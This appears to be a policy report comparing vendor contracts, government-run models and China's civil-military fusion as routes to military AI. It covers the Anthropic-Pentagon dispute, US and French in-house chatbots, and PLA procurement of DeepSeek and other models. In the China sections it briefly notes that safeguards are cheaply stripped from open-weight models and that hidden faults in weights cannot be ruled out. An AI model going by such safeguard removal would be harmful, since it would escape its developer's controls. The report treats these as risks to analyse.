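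### Whether a company should have this say

President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth added that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael had made the same point more calmly, and it is the main objection to Anthropic's position.

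Anthropic replies that it never asked to take part in military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive described the two prohibitions as covering "high-level usage areas", not operational choices. He had also acknowledged that the Pentagon was entitled to pick contractors who shared its aims, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Under this view, the company decides what to offer the government, which is free to turn it down.

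The Pentagon's conduct partly supports this reply. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", though he also said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

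The reply works less well if the company decides on exceptions as they come up. Michael complained that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for each new exception. Anthropic denies having asked for any approval role in operations, and the district court found no evidence that it had sought to restrict operational decisions other than through its usage policy. But if a commander had to phone a company during an attack, the company would be taking part in an operational decision. A prohibition whose exceptions are written in advance is much easier to defend, because the Pentagon can read it before signing and buy elsewhere if it disagrees.

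### Whether the limits would last

A company that sets its own limits can also drop them. OpenAI and Google had already removed their public restrictions on military work, and Anthropic was also under commercial pressure. TBPN Digest (2026), a news summary, reports that Anthropic loosened its general safety policy the same week Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, and that it cited competition and the absence of federal AI regulation. A spokeswoman said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Even so, it showed that Anthropic would revise an important commitment when its rivals did not share it.

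Anthropic can answer that it kept the two prohibitions even though doing so risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and the government had threatened to exclude it from defense work altogether. Amodei also said that the company had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. These decisions are better evidence of commitment than any published principle, although Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, which helps it attract staff and customers.

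One company's conduct under one chief executive is still a weak basis for a lasting safeguard. New managers or investors might decide the limits aren't worth keeping. A signed contract helps because neither the developer nor the military can then change the limits alone, but the limits expire with the contract, and the two sides can agree to remove them sooner.

### Whether refusal changes anything

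If one developer refuses, the Pentagon can turn to another. By late February 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts allowing all lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). By September, with Anthropic barred from military contracts, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved elsewhere, according to Constantin.

More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind saw this danger and signed a letter urging their employers to back Anthropic's position. They argued that the Pentagon was dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a tactic that would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, later resigned. Ma (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

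These protests did not unite the companies, but Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect. When OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard, it also announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It might have done so anyway, and the public has seen only part of the contract language that determines how restrictive those limits are. The dispute also made the Pentagon state openly what it wanted, which a quiet agreement would not have done.

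This objection weakens the values argument more than the reliability argument. A prohibition on mass surveillance achieves little if a competitor's model does the same work, but a competitor's willingness to sign is not evidence that its model can safely control a weapon. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. If Claude were too unpredictable for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would need evidence that its replacement was any better.

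## The case for models built or run by government laboratories

A state that holds a model's weights can study the model's reliability without the developer's help. It can test the model on data that vendors' staff may not see, retrain it where it fails, and keep using it if the developer closes down or changes its mind. Public officials decide what the model may do, which addresses Emil Michael's complaint about unelected companies more fully than any contract clause could, but also removes the only outsider able to refuse.

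### What a state gains by holding the weights

The break with Anthropic shows why a military might want to be independent of vendors. In March 2026, US forces were still using the company's products in operations in Iran, although the Trump administration had already declared it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defense work. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that the military would need over a month before it could begin to replace them. The government caused this break, but a vendor's bankruptcy or withdrawal could leave the same gap. A military with its own copy of a model, and the legal right to keep it, would have more time to find a replacement. The copy would also keep working if an enemy cut the connection to a distant data centre.

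Government laboratories also have data that no commercial model has been trained on. Siva Rajamanickam, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that commercial models often fall short on questions about the nuclear-weapons programme because they lack this data. Si Hammond of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, argued that the agency needs "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" on classified data. This is a clear official case for training in-house, but it comes from the agency that funds the work.

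Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, objects to commercial models for a different reason. These models are trained on enormous amounts of data that may include personal information from the open web, and she considers it too risky to mix that information with military uses. A state could leave such data out only by training its own model from scratch, not by adapting an existing one.

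A government operator can also see what its users do. The US Air Force logged and audited every exchange on its own chatbot, and users had to consent to monitoring before logging in, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025).

A military can get some of these benefits without training its own models. The Pentagon's digital and AI office describes its policy as a "commercial-first approach", and Stanley has spoken of bringing several companies' models into "government-owned environments", as eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* reported. Michael expected little disruption from replacing Claude, telling Breaking Defense that the workflows were very similar. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, is building infrastructure that can switch between models from any vendor or country,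 according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). But having several suppliers helps little if all their models share a fault, and companies would still make the next generation of models.

The closest US equivalent to a state-run frontier project is probably the Genesis Mission, a $320 million programme at the Department of Energy. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* notes that the executive order announcing it invoked the Manhattan Project. But the programme aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and its budget is tiny compared with what AI companies plan to spend on data centres. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

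### Models trained on secret data

In 2025 Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories, produced a prototype language model named Chandler. They could not easily share their data, so they used federated learning, which trains one model on data held in separate places. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data and sent out only the updated weights. Software averaged the three sets of weights into a single model and returned it for the next round. The researchers used open-source software from NVIDIA and Meta, and they tested the quality of the final model's output themselves. Their account in Sandia Lab News describes the method but gives no test scores.

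Data kept in-house is still not entirely safe, because a model trained on it can memorise parts of it. The laboratories are still working on stopping Chandler from repeating their data. Fortune (2026) raised a similar concern about secret information reaching the wrong people through training. A laboratory therefore has to treat a model trained on secret data as secret too, so fewer people can look for its faults.

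Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, has reportedly trained a language model on intercepted Arabic communications. Davies and Abraham (2025) revealed the project in March 2025 in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The unit used phone calls and text messages collected in the occupied Palestinian territories, millions of conversations according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit wanted a chatbot that understood Palestinian and Lebanese dialects and could answer questions about the people the unit was monitoring.

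The unit does not appear to have disclosed which existing model it started from, if any, or who tested the result. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the investigation, some of the public information comes from a talk by a former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the project. The model was still under development when the reporters revealed it, so its performance in use remains unknown.

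This case shows what secret data can add, since commercial developers have no comparable collection of private Arabic phone calls. It also shows the danger of removing the vendor, because Unit 8200 needed no AI company's approval to train on the recordings. The people recorded never agreed to supply them, and the unit intended to use the model on the same population. Experts quoted by Davies and Abraham warned that such systems can worsen biases and are prone to mistakes. Someone whom the model wrongly links to an armed group would have little chance of finding out or correcting the error. Unit 8200 still depended partly on companies, and Microsoft later cut off its access to some cloud storage and AI services, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

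### Government chatbots built on other people's models

Such training is unusual, and most in-house teams start with a model that a company has already trained. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024, naming it after the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet. Air Force staff could use it to draft letters and background papers or write code. Alexis Bonnell, then the laboratory's chief information officer, called it a "critical bridge" while commercial tools went through the military's security checks.

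Nordot reported that when NIPRGPT launched, the laboratory ran open-source models on its own systems and did not train them or refine them from users' input. The Air Force never disclosed which models it used, but they reportedly included Gemini and Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. By the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, an Air Force spokesperson was describing NIPRGPT as commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with the laboratory. The government ran the service, but it depended on models that companies had made.

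The team behind the Army's CamoGPT was more open about this. It began work in autumn 2023 and released the tool the following spring, and by August 2025 CamoGPT had 75,000 users, according to Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*. Three soldiers and five contractors ran it. Aidan Doyle, one of the team's data engineers, said the team did not train language models but hosted open ones from Meta, Google and Mistral. He wanted an Army-specific model, which he expected to be much better at recognising Army acronyms and giving advice based on Army doctrine.

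The Army's CamoGPT had tens of thousands of users and could process classified as well as unclassified information, but Tradewind, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products, lists it as a prototype at technology readiness level 4. On the usual nine-level scale, that means its developers have shown it working in a laboratory.

Both chatbots used retrieval-augmented generation to supply information their models had not learned. The software searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. A soldier can then ask about a new regulation without anyone retraining the model. This can reduce factual errors, but the model may still misread a passage or invent information.

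### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos went further and obtained the weights of a proprietary frontier model. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Vox reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. By August Venado was on a classified network, where scientists from all three nuclear-weapons laboratories could use it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that their work would include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

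The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and Los Alamos now uses the results as training data for AI. A vendor could hardly offer such training from its own data centre. Possessing the weights of OpenAI's o3 also gives the laboratory practical control over who can use the model and what information they can give it. But OpenAI had already chosen the original training data and taught the model how to behave. Los Alamos has published the model's name and the general purpose of the work, but it does not appear to have published any tests of how well o3 handles weapons data, although it had relevant experience from working with OpenAI to evaluate the biological risks of OpenAI's models.

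Reliability matters here because people quickly came to rely on the system. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". The move to a classified network also cut off several scientific projects that had been using Venado.

### Why the services moved to GenAI.mil

The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that he was not comfortable with the chatbot's security, especially where users might enter personal information or sensitive contract data. He thought commercial companies had already put a lot of work into security and record-keeping, so the government did not need to spend money repeating it.

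A month later the Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace, a commercial platform that eventually offered more than 23 approved models. According to DefenseScoop's *Army CIO reining in AI use cases to prevent excess costs*, Garciga expected to use more such platforms and fewer custom-built models because of computing costs and the difficulty of managing large systems. Commercial models are not cheap to run either, and he complained that people were paying for AI to answer questions that a spreadsheet could handle.

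The Pentagon's opening of GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 led the Air Force to close NIPRGPT on 31 December, months earlier than planned. More than 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used NIPRGPT. Users had three weeks to move their work without an export tool, and they would lose their chat histories, DefenseScoop reported. Users of a government model can evidently lose access to it as abruptly as a company's customers can.

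DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps also moved toward GenAI.mil, while the Coast Guard continued to improve its own platform, Ask Hamilton. The Army kept CamoGPT for research, including tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Cost, convenience and the Pentagon's preference for a single platform explain most of these decisions. The Army's security complaint is the only reason that bears directly on safety, and it concerned protecting data rather than the accuracy of the answers.

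### France combines a state agency with a national supplier

France has given the work to a permanent state agency, AMIAD (the ministerial agency for defense AI). AMIAD signed a memorandum with Mistral, a French AI company, in March 2025, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. A three-year framework agreement, which AMIAD oversees, followed in December, Army Recognition reported. The agreement lets the armed forces use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy's hydrographic service, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

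Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) says that the ministry and the company are also doing joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data. Mistral presents the collaboration as a way to ensure France's technological independence. The collaboration does reduce France's dependence on American companies, and the French government has more legal power over a French supplier than over a foreign one. But Mistral makes the models and sells them to the state, so the arrangement is partly ordinary defense contracting, and a disagreement like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could still arise.

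AMIAD's strength is that responsibility is easy to locate. Under the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' founding rules for the agency, its director answers to the minister through an executive committee that the minister chairs. But according to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, AMIAD designs and deploys AI for the forces and is also supposed to ensure that the technology is robust and safe. This dual role is a weakness, because an agency under pressure to deliver a system quickly may not test it as rigorously as others would.

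### What a laboratory loses without the developer

Few governments can train a frontier model, so a government laboratory usually adapts an existing one and inherits its faults, which can include invented facts, biases from the training data and unwanted refusals. The laboratory can retrain the model to correct a known fault, but retraining can introduce new ones. The laboratory may also lack the developer's data and test records, and a team of eight could not match a frontier developer's safety staff.

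Models on closed networks are also harder to update. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and correct a weakness for every customer at once. A copy on a closed network stays the same until someone brings in a new one, which at Los Alamos meant carrying it in briefcases under armed escort. This stability makes the model easier to test and prevents sudden changes in its behaviour, but known weaknesses remain until the laboratory deals with them.

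A vendor may lose little ability to monitor its model when a government laboratory runs it, because it may not see much of the model's military use anyway. Anthropic, for example, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude on a partner's platform. The loss of expert help is probably greater, because a contract can require the developer to send engineers, brief officials and supply newer models. Los Alamos kept some of that help by working with OpenAI, but a laboratory that downloads an open-weight model may get none.

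Letting military users choose any model can create risks. Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Axios that the command wanted to be ready in case its operators asked for an open-source Chinese model. The Air Force was stricter with NIPRGPT and said it had never loaded models from "nation state" actors. Cyber Command may have good reasons to study or use an adversary's technology, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden fault.

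### Rules, tests and records under one command

When the state runs the model, internal orders replace a vendor's usage policy. NIPRGPT's rules prohibited users from entering classified, personal, medical or export-controlled information, and made them responsible for checking whether its answers were true. A commander can enforce such rules through military discipline, which is a stronger sanction than most software companies have. But the rules mainly protected data and dealt much less with what people could use the answers for. The organisation that wrote the rules could also change them.

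The Army's training command used CamoGPT in early 2025 to search its policies and publications for material on diversity and inclusion, after President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove such programmes. A commercial usage policy might well have allowed the same task, but the decision lay entirely within the chain of command. The public learned of it through WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*, which based its account on an internal memo seen by a reporter.

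The evidence on testing does not show that government teams are more or less thorough than vendors. The Department of the Air Force said a certified Pentagon red team had tested NIPRGPT's infrastructure and models extensively and independent assessors had checked its security, but the Army still blocked the system. Since neither service published its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the Army found a real weakness or applied a stricter standard. The Army also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to open its own platform. Still, the episode shows that one part of a military can check another if it has the authority to refuse a system.

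A laboratory can also test a model with the people who will use it. The Army Research Laboratory has worked with another Army command for more than four years to develop COA-GPT, a system that helps soldiers plan operations. The laboratory regularly runs experiments with soldiers to find where the planning goes wrong, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Such trials are closer to real military work than a vendor's general tests. Tucker described months of checks before ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil, but those checks concerned security. No published study compares an in-house model with a vendor's on the same military tasks.

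Outsiders have fewer documents to request when no vendor is involved. NIPRGPT and CamoGPT both used contractors, so some records exist, and Garciga told Breaking Defense that the Army must still meet its freedom-of-information duties when it uses AI. But the Air Force restricted access to details of NIPRGPT's architecture, security and incident response. A government laboratory also has no outside party with its own reasons to make a dispute public. Anthropic's lawsuit put contract terms, emails and disputed uses of Claude on the record. An Army engineer who objected to an order about CamoGPT would have had no comparable way to take the disagreement to court.

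## The case for civil-military fusion, and how China practises it

Even a well-funded government laboratory usually has to start from a company's model. The Chinese Communist Party accepts that civilian firms will build the best models, and it tries to make sure that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use them. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the state encourages private companies and universities to work for the PLA alongside the state-owned firms that have long supplied it.

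### Why Chinese leaders favour fusion

Chinese leaders have been trying to connect military and civilian industry since the end of the Mao era. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the effort to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods, partly to make the defense industry more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and officials under him studied how other countries, including the United States, combined military and civilian research. Xi Jinping then made fusion central to his defense policy, and he wants the two sectors to form an "integrated national strategic system".

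The State Council, China's cabinet, applied the policy to AI in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. The plan called for regular communication between companies, universities, research institutes and the military industry. It also called for civilian and military organisations to transfer technology to each other and share research facilities.

The case for civil-military fusion begins with the weakness of China's arms industry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the country's defense conglomerates have struggled to develop the AI that the PLA wants, so the PLA has increasingly turned to commercial suppliers. Repeating those suppliers' work in military laboratories would use up scarce engineers and chips. Letting civilian firms compete for contracts should also push the state-owned firms to improve. The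 Party is unusually well placed to direct both civilian and military development, because it commands the army, controls the main arms manufacturers and sets industrial policy for other companies.

Chinese military researchers also cite China's dependence on foreign technology as a reason for fusion. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology said in 2024 that US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China had affected Chinese AI research "to some degree", according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that PLA researchers value the models of DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, because they can run on less advanced Chinese chips. According to one paper from the university, DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than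 models of GPT-4's class. Another Chinese study puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth of GPT-4's size. Both comparisons rest on estimates because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy or size.

China's open-weight models give its military an advantage. A PLA unit that dislikes one developer's model can download another's, and no developer can take the copy back. The Pentagon had no such choice in early 2026, when Claude was its only frontier model for classified work.

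It is less clear that state direction produced this advantage. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, not a military programme, but the state has helped the industry since then. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. The committees' Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, so they have a reason to stress the state's role.

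### From policy to contract

A Party communiqué early in Xi's rule called for guiding "superior private enterprises" into military research, production and maintenance. The government has since opened parts of military purchasing to them, and in 2017 Xi set up a central commission to coordinate fusion. Subsidies and tax incentives also encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for the PLA, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. These measures make military work attractive but don't require a particular company to hand over a particular model, and in most documented cases the PLA buys what it wants.

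A purchase begins when a PLA unit posts a request on the military's procurement website, which carries around 25,000 notices a day. The request describes the system the unit needs and invites bids, often from firms that have never worked with the military. Companies, universities and state-owned firms then bid, and the unit publishes a notice naming the winner and usually the price. Most of the AI requests Probasco and colleagues examined had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work.

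The winner may write its own software or install another company's model on the unit's computers. A supplier that does well may be able to bid for unpublished contracts, which can be more profitable than civilian sales, and can also qualify for government subsidies. The Pentagon similarly rewards successful trials under its prototype agreements.

One example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in a coal-mining region, which Cheung and Lau found had won one of the largest PLA contracts connected with DeepSeek. It has permission to work on classified projects and sells computing equipment based mainly on Huawei's chips. 100 Trust is closer to an integrator such as Palantir than to a frontier developer. It did not create the DeepSeek models, and the PLA can hire it without negotiating with DeepSeek.

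### What the contracts show

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have done the most detailed work on these purchases. In an early study, they found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. McFaul and colleagues at CSET later collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

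They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, then checked a subset by hand. They counted anything that supported AI or autonomous technology, so their data covers drones, virtual-reality training and data systems as well as language models. 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

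Of those 338 repeat winners, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", the researchers' name for companies that do not report state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. The 243 vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system.

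State-owned firms still received most of the money. Among the repeat winners, they took $242.9 million in contracts with published prices, or about 63% of the total. Nontraditional vendors took $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The average contract for a state-owned firm was worth $747,340, more than four times the average for a nontraditional vendor. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned firm. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national research institution, and its affiliates won 92.

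Universities won contracts too, including some with few known ties to the military. Tsinghua University won seven and Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of Chinese defense research rates as low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. McFaul and colleagues stress that such contracts had clear military applications and were not for basic research.

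The figures leave out classified purchases, so they probably miss much of the PLA's most important AI work. The priced contracts totalled $535.5 million over two years, while China's estimated military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. Newer firms would find it easiest to compete for small open contracts, so the figures may make private companies look more important than they are.

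### How complete fusion really is

The evidence points to a much less unified system than some foreign accounts describe, in which every Chinese technology company is an extension of the PLA. Private firms still face high barriers to entry, and state-owned firms remain protected from competition for major weapons contracts, most of which were historically open only to them. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024.

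One company, Sichuan Tengden, has crossed this barrier. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a firm that is not state-owned supplying a complete weapons system. But its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments had invested heavily in the company. Tengden is therefore a success for fusion, but not good evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

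The data on competition is mixed. Nontraditional vendors listed as bidders in the notices won 61% of the time, almost the same as the 63% for state-owned firms. But the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so the 61% leaves out private firms that lost badly or never qualified to bid.

McFaul and colleagues also do not credit the policy with the growth in private suppliers. China's commercial technology industry was expanding rapidly anyway, and many of the firms could have entered the military market without much encouragement. Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, though its aims appear unchanged. Many firms that report no state ownership almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state, so a count of "private" suppliers may overstate their independence.

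The main consequence for safety is that responsibility is widely spread. The PLA buys from hundreds of firms and universities, many of them small, and the company that trained the underlying model may have no part in the sale. The Pentagon, by contrast, tries to deal with a handful of frontier developers on similar terms.

### Which models the PLA wants, and which it uses

A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted a model, but not that anyone delivered the system or that it worked. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months of that year and found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build tools with it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also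 reports requests to deploy commercial language models and concludes that the PLA is actively adopting them.

The PLA was asking for a wider range of models by 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the notices in the House committees' report. In the earliest, from October 2024, the PLA sought to run and adapt Zhipu's GLM model family on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command information system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek. A notice in May listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all of which had to work on an internal network without internet access.

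Two notices from July 2026 show how varied the intended uses are. One was for DeepSeek or Qwen, to help write medical records and make clinical decisions. The other specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems, and included a request for support for "intelligent attack". The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

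Patents and research papers are even weaker evidence, because inventors often patent things that nobody builds. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the timing is right, the reported result does not show how accurate the assessments were.

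A few accounts come closer to actual use. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour and was said to run on DeepSeek. The unveiling does not prove that the PLA has fielded the vehicle. A senior official at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was already using DeepSeek in its research. This is probably the clearest public evidence of use in China's defense industry, but it concerns aircraft design rather than combat.

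The PLA is also drawing on foreign models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and the Chinese defense industry had adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. The foreign models include Meta's Llama, despite its licence. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models without those companies' agreement.

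### What Chinese military authors say about reliability

Chinese military writers are more critical of these models than the procurement notices might suggest. Experts from the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy warned that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles. In the research that Cheung and Lau describe, the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. (DeepSeek's full R1 and V3 models are in fact the same size, so the comparison may involve smaller versions.)

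This is a serious fault, because a commander using a model to assign targets in a hurry might not notice that its assignments were reckless. Anthropic has a similar reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but the Chinese authors came to their worry about reliability without a developer's usage policy to prompt them.

Evaluations by Chinese defense research institutes also found that the models' response times varied, that their results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and that the tests used samples too small to support confident conclusions. Some analysts feared that an enemy could manipulate open-source components or that data could leak from them. Others worried that officers would not be able to follow a model's reasoning, which would weaken human oversight and make it harder to determine who was responsible for a lethal mistake.

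Supporters of DeepSeek have proposed a three-layer safeguard of federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Watermarks can help trace a model or its output, and authentication can keep out unauthorised users, but neither would stop an authorised officer from acting on a bad recommendation. Many supporters also say that DeepSeek must pass military testing first and that humans must keep authority over it, but they don't appear to have said publicly what the passing score would be.

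### Testing and the reach of China's rules

China regulates generative AI fairly closely, but its main public rules appear not to cover the PLA's internal systems. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A PLA unit running Qwen on an isolated network provides no public service, so the measures seem not to apply to it.

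China's national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services deals largely with training data and prohibited content. A model that meets it might refuse to discuss a banned political subject but still misidentify a ship. The civilian rules were not written to measure military reliability, though they may affect a military model because developers train it to satisfy them before anyone adapts it for the PLA.

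In a position paper on military AI submitted to the United Nations in 2021, China called on countries to keep weapon systems under human control and to ensure that people could halt them at any time. Chinese defense leaders have repeated the commitment to human control. But China does not appear to have published detailed rules for carrying it out, or anything comparable to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The PLA also does not appear to have published a standard for testing language models, though it may well have internal ones.

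The contracts show that the PLA pays for testing. Beijing Jiaotong University won one to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, and to build an environment for verifying the results. Tsinghua University won another for software that generates deceptive virtual targets for drones, which could help testers learn when a targeting system fails. A drone-making subsidiary of a state aerospace firm won a contract for ways to measure how well a drone's sensors perform.

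A university that did not build the system is better placed to criticise it than the company selling it. But it may also want another PLA contract, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. The award notices list the projects but not the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found serious faults or whether the PLA delayed a system because of them.

### Whether a Chinese developer could refuse

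American officials often cite China's 2017 national intelligence law as proof that no Chinese company can refuse the state. The Federalist's *Report AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data To Red China* (2025), an article in a partisan conservative magazine, quotes the US Department of Homeland Security as saying that the law compels all Chinese firms to give the state support and assistance. But the law concerns intelligence work, so it does not follow that a company must bid for every PLA contract. Thousands of organisations compete for these contracts, so the PLA may seldom need to force anyone to take them.

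The developer's consent hardly matters in practice for an open-weight model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support, and it told the House investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA contractor can also customise and run an open-weight model without payment or agreement, and can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

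This makes it hard to judge how willingly the developers help. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, and the tenders alone cannot show whether the claim is true. The evidence on Zhipu is more direct. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed.

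No leading Chinese developer appears to have publicly turned down the PLA or published limits that the developer tried to enforce against it. The companies may agree with the PLA's aims, fear losing state funding, or have objected in private. A company that wanted to refuse would need to keep its best weights secret, and would still depend on the state for permission to operate.

### Secrecy and fault-finding

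Procurement records have given foreigners an unusually detailed view of what the PLA wants, but they are becoming harder to consult. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents because the material was sensitive, so other scholars cannot easily check how they read a particular request. The US government also hides much about its military AI contracts, but The Intercept was able to sue for some of them, which a Chinese journalist would have little chance of doing against the PLA.

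China's reliance on open-weight models makes it easier for outsiders to find faults in them. Anyone can download DeepSeek and red-team it, which is not true of Claude Gov. A foreign researcher might discover a weakness that also affects the PLA's copy. However, the PLA and its contractors can retrain a model on secret data and connect it to sensors or weapons, and the altered system may fail in ways that the public version does not. The researcher would also have no way to report a weakness to the military unit using the model, and might not want to.

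Chinese military authors have published criticism of DeepSeek's technical faults in journals and conference papers. This criticism is useful, and it suggests that the PLA does not suppress all bad news about its systems. The same authors seem much less likely to publicly criticise a decision to use the model for surveillance, or to report a deadly mistake in an operation.

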